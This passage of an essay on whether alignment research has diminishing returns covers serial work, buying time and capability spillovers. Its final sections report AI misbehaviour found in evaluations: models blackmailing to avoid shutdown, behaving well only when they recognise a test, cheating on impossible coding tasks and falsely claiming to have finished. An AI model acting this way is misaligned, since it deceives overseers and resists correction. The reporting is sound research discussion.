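| Stockfish | Tests run per day | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.52 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Logic solvers | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |

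Most of these ranges include strongly diminishing, proportional and increasing returns. For the last four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure each for the rate of progress, so they had to start from an assumed range of plausible values, from 0.08 to 12.7, which the data narrowed only modestly.

Much more data exist for the American economy, but research input and productivity rose together so closely that it is almost impossible to estimate the two exponents separately. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for this purpose, 67 years of data contain about as much information as three independent observations. They cannot reject λ = 0, under which research input would have no effect on productivity. They conclude that any belief that more researchers drove American productivity growth must rest on other reasons.

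The data give a better estimate of the ratio λ/β than of either parameter alone. Over a long period of steady growth, this ratio is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the American economy imply a ratio of about 0.32, so each doubling of research input goes with a rise of about 25% in productivity. But λ = 1 with β = 3.1 gives the same ratio as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.55, so we cannot tell from the ratio how much extra researchers would speed up progress.

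The clearest result comes from Stockfish and shows strongly diminishing returns. However, the input is the number of automated tests run on volunteers' computers, so the estimate of 0.39 describes extra testing, not extra people. The estimate could also be too high or too low if people run more tests when they expect the program to improve.

Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research inputs that found fairly strong diminishing returns, which they interpret as a sign that research is hard to divide. It seems reasonable to expect λ to be below 1 in many fields, but this evidence doesn't justify a particular value for alignment.

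### Carrying the results over to alignment

Alignment has no measure of progress comparable to transistor counts for chips or yields per acre for crops, so nobody can calculate its research productivity in the same way. Most fields with good data are also mature, with established methods and a clear idea of what counts as an improvement, so their returns may differ from those of a pre-paradigmatic field like alignment.

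The economists' definition of productivity also suits technologies that keep improving by a steady percentage. Suppose a team adds 1,000 units to a technology that starts at 1,000, and then adds another 1,000. The team has added the same amount each time, but the growth rate has fallen from 100% to 50%, so by Bloom and colleagues' measure its productivity has halved. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" Alignment researchers mostly want to finish a particular job, and there is no obvious reason why their progress must double every few years. An 18-fold fall in chip research productivity therefore doesn't mean that each new alignment researcher will achieve an eighteenth of what earlier ones did.

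Returns may also differ between an organisation and a whole field. AI Impacts suggests that countries may show increasing returns more often than universities because there are too few universities and most are too large. The same could be true of alignment, where adding a tenth organisation might help more than expanding an existing one tenfold.

Cotton-Barratt's model for a single problem is easier to apply to alignment because it needs no data from other fields. It assumes that researchers don't know how hard the problem is, which is certainly true in alignment. But the exact result depends on a guess about the range of effort the problem might require. If the plausible range for alignment were 1,000 to 100,000 person-years, each doubling of effort within it would add 15 points instead of 7.5.

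### Why a small field may still be the best place to add people

Diminishing returns can be a reason to join alignment research. If each person-year is worth less than the last, the most valuable ones come early, while the field is small. Cotton-Barratt writes the value of one more unit of effort as

value = k × B / z

where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is the total effort so far and k is the problem's tractability. With equal k and B, a person-year is worth 100 times as much in a field that has spent 300 person-years as in one that has spent 30,000. Tractability changes with effort too, but slowly. If both problems need at most 1,000,000 person-years, the advantage shrinks from 100 times to about 43 times.

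This resembles a rule that the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes, which multiplies a problem's importance, its tractability and how neglected it is. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that this multiplication is true by definition. Logarithmic returns follow only if we also assume that tractability stays the same as resources grow, so the rule itself is not evidence for them.

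A small field could also be too far from a solution for anyone to make much difference yet. Cotton-Barratt's example is travel to other stars, which is clearly hard and not solvable soon, and for which his simple calculation would badly overstate the value of more work. Supporters of expanding alignment research have to believe that useful results are already within reach.

The argument is stronger if dangerous AI may arrive soon. A technical report by the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), then a research centre at Oxford, points out that people will have done less work on a problem if they need the solution early. With diminishing returns, an extra unit of work is therefore worth more in that case. The report concludes that people should give more weight to early scenarios than their likelihood and impact alone would justify.

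An early researcher's contribution also depends on how large the field later becomes. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if the field employs 100 people in the year it solves the problem, an extra person-year today brings the solution forward by a hundredth of a year, or just under four days. If the field employs 1,000 people by then, the same person-year brings it forward by about nine hours.

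## The case that some work cannot be shared out

As long as λ is above 0, adding enough people can shorten a job to any length, however steeply returns diminish. But Nate Soares thinks alignment will take some minimum amount of time no matter how many people work on it.

### Ideas that take one person years

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares argues that finding the right concepts may require one person to think about the whole problem for years. His examples are Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He finds it hard to imagine such results without someone withdrawing for "a handful of years" to rebuild the basic ideas.

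He also thinks some progress takes generations. He interprets the history of subjects such as quantum physics as showing that a field often forms around slightly wrong concepts. Its students learn the mistakes along with the technical tools, and some are young enough to find a new way of seeing the problem. If alignment has to go through this three times, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

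These two arguments lead to quite different minimum times. A field with fifteen years left has time for someone to spend a few years rethinking the basics, but probably not for three generations of students.

Soares is replying to people who expect talented researchers and money to pour into alignment once dangerous AI is visibly close. They think this would give the field many researcher-years even if it has few calendar years. Soares doubts that the world would respond so sensibly. Even if it did, he says, the surge would help only with work that many people can do at once, such as observing how an existing AI system behaves.

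### How long the work takes

Soares illustrates his argument with invented figures. Suppose aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that each take one person five years, and people can work on all of them at once. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each. Four people can work on these side by side, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

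N researchers supply N person-years of work a year, so they need at least 1,000/N years. They also need at least 25 years, because that is how long the longest piece takes. If four of them start the long pieces immediately, then apart from some rounding

finishing time = the larger of 25 years and 1,000/N years

| Researchers | 1,000/N | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 years | 100 years |
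| 20 | 50 years | 50 years |
| 40 | 25 years | 25 years |
| 80 | 12.5 years | 25 years |
| 400 | 2.5 years | 25 years |

Returns are proportional up to 40 researchers and zero after that. Someone who measured λ while the field grew from 10 people to 20 would get exactly 1 and might then predict that 400 people could finish in two and a half years.

The ceiling of 40 is the total work divided by the length of the longest piece, so it rises if the work is less efficient. Soares suggests that, more realistically, the 900 person-years might take 1,800 people ten years, or 18,000 person-years of effort, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. If the people on the four long pieces make no such mistakes, the ceiling rises to about 720 researchers.

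On these less efficient figures, the 150 or so researchers of the early 2020s would have needed about 120 years to finish, and twice as many would have needed about 60. So someone could accept Soares's distinction and still expect proportional returns from the next few hundred recruits, though they couldn't expect the field to finish in less than 25 years.

What people work on first also matters. Suppose all 40 researchers in the original example start with the five-year pieces. Nobody is free to begin a long piece until year 20, and the field finishes in year 45 instead of year 25. This is a risk for alignment if, as UK AISI says, researchers tend to choose problems that are easy to test. Soares doesn't oppose recruitment in general. He would like far more people, though not everyone, to work on theories of agents and their goals, which he considers more serial than most current research.

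Soares argues that some alignment research cannot be shared out, so if dangerous AI is only 20 years away, neither 40 people nor 4,000 can finish that research in time. He therefore objects to most work that brings dangerous AI closer.

### Whether alignment resembles mathematics

One reader of Soares's post objected that his examples all come from mathematics and theoretical work, which may be the most serial work people do. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as rapid technological progress in wartime suggests.

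Another reader replied that the resemblance to mathematics is no coincidence, because engineers can share out a well-specified problem, while alignment researchers don't yet know, even in principle, what a solution would involve. This seems right about the wartime example. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, before the atomic bomb project began, so its engineers already had the central idea.

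UK AISI's list of separate problems is some evidence that parts of alignment have become more like engineering. But many of those problems come from particular proposals such as debate. If Soares is right that fields often form around slightly wrong concepts, researchers could solve every problem on the list and still need a new approach.

The objection that nobody knows in advance which work is serial also applies to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models. One commenter argued that some of this work has to happen in order, such as finding the best way to interpret the current kind of model in the first place, even though interpretability looks easy to divide because different people can examine different parts of a network.

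This uncertainty can be a reason to hire more people. Suppose researchers have identified 20 possible long pieces and only four matter, but nobody can tell which. To finish in 25 years, the field has to start all 20 immediately. The total work rises from 1,000 person-years to 1,400, and the ceiling rises from 40 people to 56.

### Shortening the long pieces

People who accept that theory is the bottleneck have looked for ways to speed it up. In an online discussion of Soares's argument, one participant suggested having others do all of the theorist's other tasks, including cooking and mowing the lawn, and providing experts who can answer questions on the spot. If such tasks took up 30% of a 25-year project and helpers could do all of them, the project would take 17.5 years. In the toy model, that would save more time than adding any number of theorists would.

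Another participant proposed creating hundreds of small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that about 1% would succeed. People who work well together may be hard to find. The same participant guessed, from experience in academia, that only one pair of competent researchers in 200 to 1,000 would see a new problem similarly enough, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive.

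If that guess is right, ten newcomers probably won't include a good match, because they form only 45 pairs. A hundred newcomers form 4,950 pairs, which would include between 5 and 25 good ones. Brooks saw extra pairs as a drawback, since each pair may need to talk, but here they also create more chances for a good match. Doubling the field roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so returns could increase for a while. However, the odds are one person's impression, and the right people would still have to find each other.

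Several teams can also attempt the same step by different methods. Scherer (1966) showed in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that when a project has many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, trying several at once can reduce the expected time, at a higher cost. For example, suppose each approach takes one person five years and has an independent one-in-five chance of working, and the researchers try a fixed number at a time until at least one succeeds.

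| Approaches tried at once | Expected time | Expected effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 years | 25 person-years |
| 5 | 7.4 years | 37 person-years |
| 20 | 5.1 years | 101 person-years |

Trying five approaches at once removes most of the waiting and costs about 50% more than trying one at a time. Trying 20 at once costs four times as much as trying one at a time, and the expected time still can't fall below five years because one attempt takes that long.

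If the 25 years in Soares's example are mostly false starts, a larger field could avoid much of the delay by exploring several paths at once, but it couldn't if each idea depends on the one before. Most real projects are probably a mixture, since people learn from failed attempts and lose some of that benefit when they make all the attempts at the same time.

### A ceiling that can move

The toy model's ceiling never changes, but the limit that Trammell describes rises with better tools for dividing and recombining research. He calls these tools *parallelization technology*. In his model, effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the raw inputs such as researchers and computers. In simplified form,

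effective research = the smaller of N and P

where P is the number of researchers that current tools allow to work usefully at once. If P is 1,000, going from 500 researchers to 1,000 doubles effective research. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds nothing until somebody raises P. An accurate simulator of a factory's production line would raise it, for instance, because engineers could then test many changes at the same time.

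Trammell thinks P has usually grown fast enough in the past for the shortage of researchers to matter more. This could change when AI systems do the research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers on the computers it has today. By comparison, leading AI companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as current ones.

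Most models of economic growth put no ceiling on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, and they give strange results at this scale. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates for three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40. At that exponent, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times faster, if problems got no harder. A year's progress would take about 33 minutes, although training a single leading AI model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they warn that the models may fail for very large numbers of researchers, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and computer speed is limited.

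Trammell gives similar reasons for expecting a limit. Some of the computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more computers let a company run more experiments but don't make each one shorter. Coordinating a million AI researchers would also be a problem, though it may be much easier than coordinating humans, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that switching to AI researchers could raise P a great deal, but only once.

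What happens next depends on how quickly P keeps rising. Trammell considers this for an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The three cases below assume that the usual model, which has no ceiling, predicts one.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | The explosion happens as usually predicted |
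| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Nobody yet knows which case is realistic. The paper behind Trammell's report, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, suggests looking at past improvements to AI training and running experiments with AI agents. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, different people could have found them at the same time, but if one is useful only after the other, somebody probably had to find them in order. This approach would be hard to apply to alignment, which has no agreed measure of progress.

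The limit may also set in gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a growing population of AI researchers who take the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later additions with tasks that divide less well. In that case, λ would fall steadily as the population grows. At the paper's main estimate of λ = 0.75, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 178 times faster. The paper also considers the possibility that the speed of progress is proportional to the logarithm of research effort, in which case going from 1,000 researchers to 1,000,000 would only double it.

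Trammell's model is about research in general and AI research in particular, and he gives no value of P for alignment. A clear statement of the alignment problem could plausibly count as a kind of parallelization technology in his model, since people need one before they can divide the work. If so, a few theorists who found the right concepts would raise P for everyone else, and even somebody who plans to put a million AI agents to work on alignment would have a reason to fund slow theoretical work now.

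### Letting AI finish the work

Other people doubt that humans need to finish the serial work. One commenter on Soares's post suggested starting with a "craft" of alignment, meaning practical methods that work on current AI systems without a full theory. Researchers could use those systems to help improve the methods before anyone builds more capable ones, and then repeat the process. As long as the craft stays ahead of AI capabilities, nobody needs a complete theory in advance.

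AI systems could also do serial research faster than people. A system that completed each step ten times as fast would finish a 25-year piece of work in two and a half years, without dividing it. The need for a new generation of researchers might delay progress less too, because a company can train a new model in months. But the new model would still learn from the existing literature, including any mistaken concepts in it.

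This plan works only if AI capabilities improve slowly enough for researchers to keep up. The commenter expected at least a few years between AI as capable as a rather dim person and AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer before AI far surpassed humans. They thought that even then, staying ahead would in practice require people to agree not to build systems they didn't know how to align.

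Handing research to AI systems also requires that people can trust them with it. Chan and colleagues report that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that recent ones have become harder to oversee. These failures are a particular problem in conceptual research. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, but there may be no comparable test of whether an AI system has found the right way to think about minds.

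### Buying time

If the decisive work is serial, people who want to help could try to delay dangerous AI instead of joining the research, an approach called *buying time*. In the toy model with a deadline 20 years away, five extra years would let a field of 40 or more people finish just in time.

Buying time can also make sense when returns are proportional. In another online discussion, one participant wrote progress as

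progress = N × w × t

where w is how much each of the N researchers achieves in a year and t is the number of years left. Increasing any of the three by 1% gives the same result. In a field of 300 people, the average researcher does about 0.3% of the work. Somebody who stops doing research to buy time therefore breaks even if each year of their effort delays dangerous AI by 0.3% of a year, or a little over one day. In a field of 3,000 they need to gain only about three hours. If returns to hiring diminish, they need less still, because the field loses less when they leave.

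Another participant pointed out that perhaps 30,000 people were working to advance AI capabilities. If they all contributed equally and progress were proportional to their number, persuading one of them to stop for a year would delay dangerous AI by about 17 minutes. A person would have to persuade about 100 of them to stop for a year to match the one day that an average year of alignment research contributes. AI companies also have a reason to adopt a cheap alignment method that somebody gives them, whereas slowing down goes against their interests.

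Governments could gain more time than individuals can through persuasion. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, want policymakers to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Governments might require safety measures before a company continues, or limit how much AI capabilities can increase in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research projects in data centres. Chan and colleagues warn that these controls could delay AI's benefits, and that a government could use them to slow down every company except one it favours.

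Alignment researchers also have to be able to use the extra time, and some steps may be impossible until more capable systems exist. The commenter who thought interpretability was partly serial gave an example from image recognition. People can make little sense of what very simple networks learn from pictures of handwritten digits, but they can mostly understand what larger networks learn from photographs. A pause before anyone had built the larger networks would have delayed that discovery too, though theorists who don't need new systems to study would have benefited from every year of the pause.

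## The case that alignment work also speeds up dangerous AI

Alignment research could work against efforts to delay dangerous AI. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) says he and many others think some alignment and safety work has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligent AI, and may have done harm.

### How a safety result raises capabilities

Work that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call such capability gains *capabilities externalities* and show how pursuing safety goals can produce them. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by expressing the right amount of confidence, or by honestly reporting what it has concluded. Getting more facts right also makes it more capable in general, so they advise safety researchers to work on confidence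 and honesty instead. Teaching a model what people prefer has a similar side effect because people prefer smarter models. Training a model to write the summaries and computer code that users rate highly may mostly make it better at summarising and coding.

Safety research can also help other researchers build more capable systems. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) is about training AI systems on feedback from specialists, in the hope of improving performance on tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research. It acknowledges that better reward models, which predict how people would judge a system's output, might also make advanced systems more capable and bring the danger sooner. Interpretability research could have the same effect if understanding how a model works helps engineers build a better one.

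Some safety results attract money or weaken caution. Customers are more willing to pay for a system they trust, and the income can pay for a more powerful successor. *Representation Engineering* (2023) presents methods for making models more transparent and easier to control. It warns that this work might make people worry less about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Companies or countries might then race harder.

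People also move from safety to capabilities work. MATS, a training programme, calls this a real concern but says that most of its trainees would have worked in AI anyway. MATS also pays much less than an industry internship, which makes it less attractive to people who just want a career in AI. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one reader cited an analysis in which 78% of the programme's alumni were doing alignment research and 1.4% working on capabilities. Someone from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of about eight alumni in safety jobs to one in a capabilities job.

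### Comparing the two kinds of progress

Many people think research that spills over into capabilities is worth doing if it advances alignment more than capabilities. This is close to *differential technological development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 term for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

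The same reader used the ratio to defend training programmes. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1.

Whether this helps depends on λ. If capabilities progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, dangerous AI arrives about 5% sooner. At λ = 1, safety researchers work 50% faster and get about 43% more done before it arrives. At λ = 0.5 they get about 17% more done, and at λ = 0 they get 5% less done, even though the ratio improves by the same amount in all three cases.

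The ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress can also mislead when returns are proportional, because a project that advances alignment twice as much as capabilities can still leave the field further behind. Suppose solving alignment and building dangerous AI each take 100 units of progress, and alignment has reached 10 while capabilities have reached 90. A project that adds two units to alignment and one to capabilities completes about 2% of the remaining alignment work but uses up a tenth of the remaining time.

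Soares objects that no amount of parallel work can make up for lost serial time. In his toy model, some pieces of the work take 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away and spillovers from alignment research bring it two years closer, nobody can finish those pieces, even if that research has completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

Nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, so losing two years would lower the field's odds of finishing in time without making failure certain. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 40 years from now, the field has a 50% chance of getting the 25 years it needs. If every possible date moves two years closer, that chance falls to about 43%.

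Soares also assumes that serial work is the bottleneck. If there are too few people to finish the parallel work, the field fails even with 25 years to spare for the serial work. In that case, extra researchers could be worth some lost time.

One commenter on Soares's post asked whether building dangerous AI also involves serial work. If it does, and if that work determines when dangerous AI arrives, spillovers from alignment research that help only with the parallel work would hardly bring the date forward. The commenter suspected that Soares thinks capabilities research has little or no serial work left.

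### How much time one researcher can cost

The break-even calculation for buying time can also show how much time a new researcher may cost, once λ is added to allow for diminishing returns:

progress = N^λ × T

Here T is the time until dangerous AI. One more researcher raises N^λ by a fraction of about λ/N. If that person's work also shortens the time by t, the field loses a fraction t/T of its progress. The gain and the loss cancel when

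t ≈ λT/N

With 600 researchers and five years left, a new researcher is worth adding at λ = 1 if their work over the five years brings dangerous AI closer by less than about three days in total.

| Parallel exponent | 600 researchers, 5 years left | 600 researchers, 20 years left | 6,000 researchers, 5 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 3.0 days | 12.2 days | 7.3 hours |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5 days | 6.1 days | 3.7 hours |
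| λ = 0 | none | none | none |

The last row is Soares's case. If only serial time counts, an extra researcher can't make up for the loss of even an hour.

The acceptable loss shrinks as the field grows, so a field of 100 people could be right to ignore small spillovers that a field of 10,000 should not. Similarly, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts about how to expand safety research, describes safety research that advances capabilities as "not safely scalable" to a broader research community.

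The calculation assumes that researchers are equally productive, that the field stays the same size and that every unit of progress is equally valuable. If the field is growing or its tools are improving, the final days before dangerous AI arrives would be the most productive, so losing them would reduce progress by more than the formula predicts. The formula also leaves out any benefit of getting advanced AI sooner, such as earlier cures for diseases.

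### Keeping capability effects to a minimum

Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure spillovers instead of guessing at them. They think a team should test how much its method improves both safety and general performance.

Their example is anomaly detection, which means getting a system to notice when it faces something unusual. More accurate image-recognition models also tend to be better at this. A team could therefore improve anomaly detection just by building a more accurate model, but capabilities researchers would have done that anyway. Other methods improve anomaly detection without substantially improving accuracy, and these add safety that would not have come by default.

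At a minimum, they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. Their stricter recommendation is to avoid advancing general capabilities at all. They do not consider capabilities bad in themselves, because a more intelligent system may avoid more mistakes. But it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control. Plenty of people already work on capabilities, while many important safety problems are neglected.

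The strict rule avoids the main weakness of the ratio view, since research that doesn't shorten the time available is acceptable even if the decisive work is serial. But it rules out projects that would be worth a small loss of time if returns are close to proportional. At λ = 1, a researcher in a field of 600 who shortens the time available by one day but contributes three days' worth of progress still helps overall.

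Soares himself is less strict, and doesn't oppose all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He accepts that the theoretical work he favours could occasionally speed up AI a great deal, and asks researchers to be careful about publishing results that might do so. He thinks mainstream results are more likely to speed up AI but usually by less, because somebody else would probably have had the same idea within a few months or years.

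It can be hard to tell which technologies make people safer. Nielsen points out that a missile shield looks defensive, but critics of Ronald Reagan's proposed shield argued that it could make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it might help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way.

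Researchers also have reasons to judge their own work generously. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that they may describe capability advances as safety research to appeal to funders, and companies may do so to look responsible. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal for a systematic study of the question, raises the possibility of motivated reasoning, since people want to keep doing the research they already do. Measurements like the ones Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would help, but they can't capture every spillover. For example, testing a model's accuracy wouldn't show that a paper had made governments less cautious.

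### Whether one researcher makes a difference

A common reply is that one safety researcher hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives. By the earlier estimate, the average capabilities researcher brings dangerous AI about 17 minutes closer each year, or an hour and a half over five years. To cancel out their own contribution, an alignment researcher in a field of 600 would have to speed up AI by the same amount as 50 average capabilities researchers at λ = 1, or 25 at λ = 0.5.

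MATS estimated in 2023 that one additional typical trainee working on safety was worth five to ten additional typical capabilities researchers. It thought that many capabilities researchers worked on things that mattered little, such as image generation, and that safety had more easy problems left. The commenter from MATS now puts the figure closer to 100, but doesn't think ten is unreasonable. All these figures are judgements, but they suggest that a programme with eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities does far more good than harm, unless the decisive work has to be done in sequence.

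The argument depends less on what a typical researcher does than on how often the field produces a major advance in capabilities. If one alignment researcher in 100 discovers something that brings dangerous AI a year closer, the average speedup is 3.7 days per researcher, which is above the break-even point for λ = 1. If only one in 1,000 does, the average is about nine hours.

The largest effects may have come from founding companies. Another commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of efforts to get people working on AI risk. If so, the commenter thought, those efforts have probably done more harm than good so far. The grantmaker who wrote the post replied that without those efforts the world would face the same dangers more blindly, and probably not much later. The grantmaker also expects future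 recruits to speed up AI much less, because it now attracts so much money and interest for other reasons. This seems reasonable for a typical recruit, though one might still found another influential company.

### Whether faster AI could help

Spillovers can make companies more likely to adopt safety methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that companies are more likely to add a safety feature if it costs them little. A method that also improves the product is a net gain for the company, so companies may adopt it without pressure from governments. One commenter on Soares's post thought that changing developers' attitudes often matters more than changing when dangerous AI arrives.

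The same commenter cared most about the time between people understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and someone building a strongly superhuman system. They guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the whole future. Building systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen the period, which would make some capabilities work useful. But another participant asked why such work would lengthen the period instead of making it both start and end sooner.

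Some alignment research may also need more capable AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against a race but gives two reasons why this may be true. Researchers often can't tell whether results from weak systems will apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems could do some of the research themselves. If this is right, an extra year with today's models could be worth less than a year with better ones, but the formula above treats them as equal.

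Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that safety researchers don't have to build these systems, because other people will build them anyway. Safety researchers can study the systems once they exist, and they have plenty of other problems to work on in the meantime.

Some capabilities researchers say they would stop and work on alignment once AI becomes dangerous enough. Soares doubts that waiting until then would leave much time. He expects several groups to make the key discoveries at about the same time, researchers to share too much before they become secretive, and poor security to let others steal the rest. He also thinks excited people would persuade themselves that it was safe to continue.

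When better systems arrive sooner, researchers usually have less time with each one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development becoming twice as fast. Researchers would then have half as long to study systems at each capability level, or to use them for safety work, before more capable ones replaced them. For example, they might have one year instead of two with the last models before dangerous AI.

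Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a lot of safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous. These findings are useful only if developers can respond by slowing down or stopping, and competition makes that harder. A spillover that intensifies a race can therefore reduce the value of existing safety research.

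## Is alignment research still without a shared framework, and does that lower returns?

Only some parts of alignment research now look much like what Kuhn called a mature science, which has agreed problems, shared methods and accepted standards of success. The agreed problems came first. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits an early paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a technical agenda of five problems. These included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by cheating, and *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Researchers are still working on both, but they often disagree about what would count as solving them.

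In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. They can check "number go up" research by seeing whether a clear measurement improved, and what he calls normal science by experiment or mathematical proof. They can check *conceptual research* only by thinking about the result and arguing. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research here because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

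Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a weak one of judging conceptual research such as philosophy and futurism. His "normal science" is looser than Kuhn's, since people can run good experiments without sharing a framework. By Kuhn's marks, the main kinds of alignment work stood roughly like this in 2026:

| Kind of work | Agreed problems | Shared methods | Accepted standard of success |
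|---|---|---|---|
| Training away measured failures | Yes | Mostly | Partly, for current models |
| Interpretability | Broadly | Several | No |
| Oversight of stronger systems | Yes | Competing proposals | Only where people know the right answer |
| Conceptual work on superhuman systems | Broadly | No | No |

### Training away measured failures

After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, developers train it further to behave as they want. This stage is called *post-training*. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, describes how the company measures the results. An AI auditor receives a scenario, such as one in which the model being tested is about to be shut down, and tries to get the model to misbehave. Another AI system then judges the transcript.

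Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's best model of the time. Simple methods reduced some failures, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to almost zero.

Researchers doing this work have a list of failures and a score to improve, so a newcomer can probably be useful quickly. They are less sure what a good score shows, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Leike thinks this had a minor effect on the models of his employer, Anthropic. The company removed some training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and the finished model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less. But he is judging his own company's work and says he can't speak for other companies' models.

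Newer models still misbehave on hard tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

Machine-learning researchers outside alignment agreed on a standard of success long ago. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces this standard to DARPA, an American defence research agency, which established the practice of testing programs on the same data with the same measure. Public rankings then showed which methods scored highest.

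*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety research needs a stricter standard because it aims to ensure that certain disasters never happen, while ordinary research rewards better average performance. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time is easily better than one that does so 99% of the time, but if people use it a million times a day, it still misbehaves a thousand times a day.

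### Interpretability

People who study the internals of models share a vocabulary. *Features* are patterns of activity inside a model that stand for concepts, and *circuits* are parts of the network that carry out a recognisable procedure, such as copying. Many also work from the hypothesis that the same features and circuits appear in different models. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that most of the successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. It also cites an argument that the field has no way to judge results by whether anyone can act on them, and that few findings have led to concrete performance improvements.

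According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), there are no accepted measures of whether an explanation is faithful to the model, complete or useful. Researchers can therefore struggle to tell a real explanation from a plausible story they have imposed on the network. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi were still proposing a definition of the field in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They would count an explanation only if it is about the network itself, refers to real things inside it, traces a chain of causes and makes predictions that could turn out false.

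Most interpretability is normal science by Carlsmith's definition. Researchers can change a feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. He points out that such experiments run at computer speed, which gives alignment researchers an advantage over biologists. So interpretability researchers can check many individual claims without agreeing on how much those claims matter taken together.

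### Oversight of stronger systems

People will need to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Most proposals for doing this have AI systems break a hard question into easier ones, or debate it in front of a human judge. Researchers can score some of this work with a measure called *performance gap recovered*. Suppose a weak supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, and a stronger model reaches 80% when trained on the right answers. If the stronger model reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers, it has recovered three-quarters of the 20-point gap.

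Calculating that score requires knowing the right answers, which people may not know for a system well beyond human ability. Leike writes that his team spent a good part of 2025 on hard *fuzzy tasks*, meaning tasks without a clear test of success, and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why, but its best guess is that careful reasoning didn't help on the fuzzy tasks for which it had correct answers.

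Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is more encouraging in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). He says basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, although people have put less effort into them than he hoped.

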